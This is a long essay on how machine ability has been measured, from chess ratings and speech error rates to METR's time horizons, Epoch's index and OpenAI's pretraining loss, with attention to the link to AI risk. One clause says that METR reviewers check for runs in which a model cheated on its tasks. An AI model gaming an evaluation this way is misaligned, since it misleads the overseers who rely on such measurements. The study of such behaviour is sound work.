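A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, then the replies, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches, mainly by counting pieces. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so checking every move would multiply the work by about 35 with each extra level. But once a program has found one good reply to a move, it can often reject the move without checking the other replies. Regan explains that in the best case this reduces the multiplier to about its square root, or 6.

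Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, measured the effect of an extra level of search by having versions of Belle play each other. Between ratings of 1400 and 2000, each level added around 200 points. If computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, they become six times as fast in four to five years, which is enough for one more level, so hardware alone would add 40 to 50 points a year. Arrhenius's rule for carbon dioxide has the same form, since each doubling of the concentration adds about the same amount of warming.

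The match with the observed gain is a little too close. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) points out that such a match would leave no room for better software, and that an extra level of search added less once programs were rated above 2000. In tests on equivalent hardware, the best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of itself. Grace roughly estimates that hardware produced half of the progress.

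The trend continued past the human level. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined Swedish ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found nearly linear growth. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress, and part of it came from a change of test computer.

Human opponents were an imperfect standard for measuring chess machines because, unlike a reference gas, they reacted to what was being measured. Berliner thought that much of Hitech's rise to a rating of 2359 by 1986 came from opponents who played carelessly because they did not take a machine seriously. Two years later, about a third of players were refusing to face computers, and some of the others had collected and studied Hitech's games.

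### The speech tests

From the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, and NIST, the government's standards laboratory, ran shared tests of speech recognition. Different laboratories ran their programs on the same recordings, and NIST compared the transcripts with a correct version. NIST's *ASR Metrics* defines the result as

word error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the correct version.

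Suppose someone says "the ice did not melt in May" and the program writes "the ice did melt in the May". It has dropped "not" and added "the", which makes two errors in seven words, or an error rate of 29 per cent. The first error reverses the meaning and the second is harmless, but both count the same. Human typists also make errors, and NIST found a rate of 10.3 per cent in their captions for one collection of news broadcasts.

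The best-known summary, NIST's chart *Speech to Text*, plots error rates from 1988 on a scale where the step from 100 to 10 per cent is as large as the step from 10 to 1, so an error rate that falls by the same proportion every year makes a straight line. The chart has separate lines for read speech (with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words), spontaneous speech, news broadcasts and conversation. As programs got better at one kind of speech, the organisers added harder ones, where error rates started high again. An average over all the tests could have got worse while every program was improving, so only comparisons within one kind of speech mean much.

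*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate for English news broadcasts fell from 16.2 per cent in 1997 to 13.5 per cent in 1998. If the rate kept falling by 2.7 points a year, it would reach zero in 2003, but if it fell by a sixth each year, it would still be 5.4 per cent in 2003 and would never reach zero. Two years of data are too few to choose between these natural extrapolations, which differ near human accuracy, where the forecast matters.

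Conversational speech was hard for machines to recognize. Grace quotes the speech researcher Roger Moore, who claimed in 2012 that progress was slowing and that error rates seemed to be approaching a floor of 20 to 50 per cent. Moore had also extrapolated from the amount of training data. On broadcast news, errors fell by the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, and he calculated that a perfect score would take between 600,000 hours of recordings (68 years of continuous listening) and 10 million.

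Error rates later fell below the plateau. By 2017 IBM had an error rate of 5.5 per cent on Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversations, down from 6.9 per cent a year earlier and close to the 5.1 per cent it measured for people (Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*). The test somewhat overstates the machines' accuracy because most of its speakers also appear in the training recordings, but this flaw is much too small to explain a fall from 20 per cent or more. The change came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) classes its effect on speech recognition as a discontinuous advance. The plateau had been a limit of the older methods, which no one could have learned from the error rates alone.

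### Grace's survey

Grace's report covered chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, and machine learning. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and the largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. In most areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

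*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's announcement, the report was meant to improve understanding of the intelligence explosion, Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an explosion might take about as long. She added that past rates were not a strong guide, because machines might do research faster than people.

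This used data more carefully than Good did, but it did not measure the size of each generation's gain compared with the last, which his argument needed. The six series showed how fast human researchers improved programs. They did not show how much a better program speeds up the next improvement, and a better chess program does not speed it up at all.

The survey was more reassuring about machine learning than later progress justified. Grace found "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy on several tasks. She quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said that a trivial method often does fairly well, moderate effort adds something, enormous effort adds a bit more, and then progress almost stops below the human level. His example was software that extracts facts from news stories, which scored about 40 per cent in 1979 and roughly 65 per cent some 35 years later, though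 he warned that the scores were not really comparable. The report did mention a sign of change, but only as an anecdote after the trend data. In October 2012 a neural network had won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, when its rivals had 25 per cent. AI Impacts later added a note that progress in machine learning had sped up since 2013.

### Who took the numbers as a warning?

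Before MIRI, hardly anyone connected these series with danger. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy saying he played to "defend the human race against the coming invasion", but he was talking about chess. Good was better placed than most to make the connection, since he published a detailed plan for a chess program in 1968, but there was only one rating that year, too few to show a trend.

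Moravec drew the boldest conclusion, that machines would match people in more common skills as general-purpose computers grew more powerful, and he presented it as a promise. He estimated that Deep Blue had about 3 per cent of the processing power of a human brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3 per cent efficiency. The efficiency figure is a guess that makes the calculation work, so the chess result did little to confirm his estimate of the brain's processing power.

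Coles asked what victory over the champion would mean for the rest of AI and answered, "Sadly, not much." A machine that won by searching hundreds of millions of positions might show how to build one for checkers or Go, but the method did not carry over to robotics. Researchers had long called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect that geneticists study because it is simple. Coles replied that someone who fully understood the genetics of fruit flies would still be a long way from understanding elephants. The speech tests supported his view, because even within speech recognition, success with read sentences had not carried over to conversation. Grace had a related worry, that easily measured abilities probably improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, partly because researchers work on what is measured.

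Other people thought that critics kept changing the standard for intelligence. In her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer managed something new, critics declared that it was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler similarly said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If each task stops counting as evidence of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, no series of results can be a warning, however rapid the improvement.

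Earlier predictions help show whether people had a fair reason to discount progress in chess or were making an excuse. In 1958 Simon and two colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so they were wrong about what chess requires, and people who changed their minds about chess in 1997 were learning from evidence. Coles didn't change his standard in response to the match either, because he gave his verdict three years before it.

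The discount was less justified for speech after about 2012. Deep learning improved image recognition as well as speech, and by 2017 it seemed to be helping with translation, whereas chess search had never spread like that. Someone who followed only the chess ratings would have seen a steady, predictable rise that was a poor guide to other skills, and would have missed the more important change, which appeared as a sudden break in several error rates at once.

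## Why there was no general measure of machine ability before the 2010s, and what the later ones show

Before the 2010s, chess ratings and speech error rates each covered one skill, but nobody had a comparable record of general machine ability. This is slightly odd, because researchers had been arguing about general machine intelligence since 1950, and a yearly test would have cost much less than the Mauna Loa observatory. There are several possible explanations, and the history supports some much better than others. Perhaps nobody agreed on what to measure, the available tests were too easy to game, or nobody would pay. Few people believed that a more capable machine would be more dangerous, and an accurate record might have looked so unimpressive that it reassured people.

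### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about a billion bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

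Turing's prediction is more specific than anything in Wiener's or Good's warnings. He was right about memory, since a billion binary digits is only 125 megabytes and home computers could store far more than that by 2000. The imitation game also produces a number, the share of interrogators who guess wrongly, so researchers had at least one measure they could have recorded every year.

The number depends on the rules of the test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that a machine would not stand a chance for a long time if any question were allowed, and Turing agreed that it would take at least 100 years. He had earlier predicted about 50 years for a five-minute test with an average interrogator. Chemists in the 1950s also disagreed widely about how much carbon dioxide was in the air, but Keeling could settle the matter with a better instrument because they agreed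 on what they were measuring. Better instruments would not help people agree on how long the interrogator should have or how clever the questions should be.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring a contest based on Turing's game, and it ran almost every year until 2019. The rules of the first contest limited each program to one topic. The winner, PC Therapist, had the topic "whimsical conversation", which made its irrelevant replies look like jokes, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges took a human expert on Shakespeare for a machine because she knew so much.

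By 2008 the judges could ask about anything, and the best program, Elbot, fooled three of twelve. A graph of this result and the 1991 one would show machine ability falling from 50 to 25 per cent. The change of rules could explain the fall, and so could chance, because with so few judges the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman passed Turing's threshold by fooling ten of thirty judges. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful version of the test in 2025. Interrogators took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a character. They took ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, for the human 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, another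 OpenAI model, 21 per cent of the time when it had no character to play. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA by any other standard, so the game is a bad scale of ability even when it gives a clear result at the top.

Gaming is therefore a good explanation for why Turing's test never became a useful series. The explanation that researchers kept outgrowing their tests is less convincing, because that became a serious problem only when progress became fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how quickly models outgrew MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring successive AI systems) with multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When it came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9 per cent, and guessing would have scored 25. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent, and about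 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so the scores no longer distinguish the models, a problem called saturation. A set of questions like MMLU's written in 1960 would have lasted for decades.

### ALPAC and Lighthill

In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up a committee, ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, with no immediate or predictable prospect of becoming useful. American funding for the field then largely stopped for over a decade.

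For ALPAC, the psychologist John Carroll had readers rate the intelligibility of human and machine translations of Russian passages, sentence by sentence, on a nine-point scale. Anyone could have repeated this every few years with the same passages, and the committee recommended further work on methods of evaluation. But the agencies had wanted to know whether to keep paying for translation programs, and once they decided not to, they had little reason to keep rating the translations.

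Britain had a similar review without the measurement. The Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill relied on reading and on conversations with researchers. He wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same rapid multiplication of options that chess programs face as they look further ahead. John McCarthy and Donald Michie argued with him on BBC television, but both sides relied on expert impressions. The council then limited most of its support to a few universities.

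Both episodes suggest that nobody would have paid for a long record of general machine ability. But a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because DARPA later paid for years of speech tests. It was buying speech recognition and wanted to know which programs worked. No agency had a similar reason to test for general intelligence, because nobody was buying it.

### Would an early record have warned anyone?

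Later measurements give some idea of what a general record would have looked like. Lee reports that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about two seconds. After that, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every six or seven months. If the same trend had held for the previous twenty years, which is not a safe assumption, the figure for 1999 would have been about a tenth of a billionth of a second. No task is that short, so the programs of 1999 would have scored zero.

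Someone who had started such a record in 1958 would therefore have had about sixty years of readings at or near zero. Like the flat early ozone readings at Halley Bay, they would have shown no sign of what was coming. ALPAC and Lighthill described the programs of their time fairly accurately, and their readers concluded that little was going to happen. A numerical record would probably have strengthened that conclusion. The lack of one therefore weakened warnings about machines less than one might expect, though this does not explain why nobody kept one.

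### No accepted link from ability to harm

Arrhenius and Plass gave people a reason to care about carbon dioxide in particular, but AI researchers had no comparable guide to which ability to watch. Programming skill would matter most if the danger came from machines that improve themselves, and Turing's game would look more relevant if it came from machines that deceive people. Few people took either possibility seriously, so hardly anyone had a reason to choose which ability to watch.

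This is probably the most important explanation, because it also helps account for the lack of a quantity to measure and of money to measure it. But a record can begin before people accept that there is a harm. Keeling's first grant came from a foundation worried about smog, and chess players rated programs because they liked chess. Before the 2010s, there was no reason to measure machine ability across many tasks at once.

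Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no clear signal would come later either. He cited a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. When people were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent for human-level AI until it was almost too late.

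Yudkowsky's main reason was that experts judge how far away something is by how hard it looks with the tools they have. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one person suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The best programs reached about 90 per cent on these in 2019.

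Katja Grace replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that fire alarms are a poor model for how the public comes to worry about a danger, since people also act on evidence that builds up gradually. Events have partly supported her. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which made worrying about AI much more respectable. The statement followed the release of ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried, rather than any measured trend. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about how long it would take for this worry to become socially acceptable. He has a better case on timing, because even the series built since 2017 do not show when AI will become dangerous.

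### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, first published the best known of these series in March 2025. The series expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

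P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 0.9. The model then has a 35 per cent chance at a four-hour task, and to have an 80 per cent chance it needs a task of about 26 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster at tasks they can do. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, not the model's chance at each one. On tasks near the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

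These are the values that Lee gives. The one for GPT-5.2 follows from his remark that the next leader doubled it.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

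METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint from the New York Times, puts the more recent doubling time at three to four months.

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

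The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and METR has to find experienced programmers who can spare a month. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

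### Epoch's stitched index

Another way round saturation is to join many short-lived benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this at the research group Epoch AI with the model

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. This is nearly the formula for chess ratings, with a benchmark in place of one of the players. If α is 2, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one that is 0.55 units better scores 75.

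A computer finds the capability of each AI model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never given the same test can then be placed on the same scale, provided that other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

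Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, including this index and METR's time horizon. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

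Critics object that general ability has no meaningful scale. A rise in carbon dioxide from 315 to 316 ppm adds the same number of molecules to a given amount of air as a rise from 415 to 416. But a rise from 130 to 140 on Epoch's index may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150, because the spacing depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and give different spacing. The time horizon has a real unit, but the same problem arises if people treat it as a measure of ability. In hours, the step from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 was as large as all the progress up to GPT-5.2, while on a logarithmic scale it was one of many doublings.

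In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easier range.

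The objection applies to the size of each step, but mostly not to the order of the models. We can see without equal units that the models of 2026 can do many things that those of 2023 could not. Equal units matter a great deal for claims that progress is speeding up, which are the claims people most want these graphs to settle. The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's series is weaker support than it looks, because both depend on similar kinds of task and could share a distortion.

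### OpenAI's record of its own models

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of a different kind. Language models learn by predicting the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss is the average error in those predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them:

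L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most advances in AI draw on this ability to predict, so developers should use it as a shared measure. He acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors, and considers shared safety measures more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity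 fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

The factor of seven depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten, and says that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape was an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

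Even if the break is real, it may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than AI progress in general. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so a sudden fall in loss could be the combined effect of two years of ordinary research. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation quite well.

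Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, in the years before 2026, while METR's time horizon went from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. The progress that didn't show up in the loss came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress. Accurate measurements of the loss alone would have been reassuring in 2025.

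### Compared with Mauna Loa

| | Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | METR's time horizon | Epoch's index | OpenAI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | molecules per million | human working time | points on a fitted scale | average prediction error |
| Noise | under 0.1 ppm for a day's mean, against a rise of about 0.9 ppm a year in the 1960s | from 5 to 66 hours for one model in 2026 | 3 to 5 points for early reasoning models, against a rise of 14 a year | uncertain, because the sample of code is small |
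| Method | infrared analyser and traceable reference gases for decades | larger set of tasks in early 2026, longer tasks added in November | new benchmarks join the fit | one set of code, but perhaps a change in how models divide text into tokens |
| Who keeps it | Scripps and NOAA, separately | METR | Epoch AI | OpenAI |

The noise in the two measurements is easiest to compare when converted to time. An error of 0.1 ppm equals less than six weeks of the rise in carbon dioxide in the 1960s. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. That is about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, or 26 months if it doubles every seven.

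The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the latest horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, even though a systematic error in those times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Keeling's reference gases had caused a similar constant error. A bias that grows with task length would be worse, like the drift in his standards. It could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

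None of the AI series has a second, independent record to check it, as the Keeling Curve has in NOAA's measurements on the same mountain. METR comes closest to independence. According to The Star, it is funded mainly by philanthropies, but it takes free computing credits from AI companies and depends on them for early access to models. Google DeepMind paid for the work behind Epoch's index, but the code and scores are public, so anyone can check the calculation. OpenAI's loss record is the least independent, because nobody outside the company has both the base models and the code they were tested on. Anthropic used different data, so the two companies' curves can't be compared directly, much like readings from two observatories with no common reference gas. A company can also decide what the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*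 (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

AI companies also try to push their trend upwards, as chipmakers did with Moore's law. The Star reports that they compete for longer time horizons, and they can train their models on tasks similar to those in the tests.

The largest difference from the Keeling Curve is in the link to harm. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks the most likely route to Good's intelligence explosion is AI that fully automates AI research, and performance on long software tasks is a plausible proxy for that ability. But when The Star's reporter asked METR's researchers for the chance that such an explosion would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1 per cent to around 10 per cent. By contrast, Plass's estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was only about twice the lowest estimates made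 over the next decade or so.

The link between METR's tasks and ordinary work is also uncertain. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had actually made them 19 per cent slower. By early 2026 METR estimated a real speed-up of about 20 per cent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is mainly evidence against using the extrapolations to predict what AI will do in a workplace, since METR never claimed that its tasks were typical of workplace tasks.

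Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is easier to define than any of these abilities. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But compute is an input, so it doesn't measure what a model can do.

### Did the new series change anyone's mind?

There is good evidence that the METR chart changed some forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revised upwards an earlier forecast of a horizon between about 15 and 40 hours by the end of 2026, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Because that forecast gave a range in advance, it could be checked against the measurement within weeks and found to be probably too low, which was never possible with Good's forecast.

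METR's November report on Anthropic, which estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, had a wider effect. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it moved many people towards expecting advanced AI sooner. Davidson (2026) is one of them. In *Updates from METR report*, he also moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion, after trying to work out whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next one enough to keep the process accelerating. But these readers already followed AI closely and had accepted the general argument. The report changed when they expected advanced AI more than it changed their view of whether AI is dangerous.

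The effect of METR's chart on investors is harder to judge. The Star describes Wall Street studying the chart and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope that it keeps rising. Much of that money would surely have gone into AI anyway, because customers were buying the products. If the chart did increase the spending, it has helped to pay for faster progress, even though METR keeps it partly to warn of danger.

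Policy consists mostly of proposals. Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and to promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has linked this to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to set safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit on loss. According to Lorica, one drawback is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

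Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on loss would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. A cap would therefore cut the speed of progress by about half at most, if the leading companies' private models behave the same way. Developers might also find ways to raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be highly capable.
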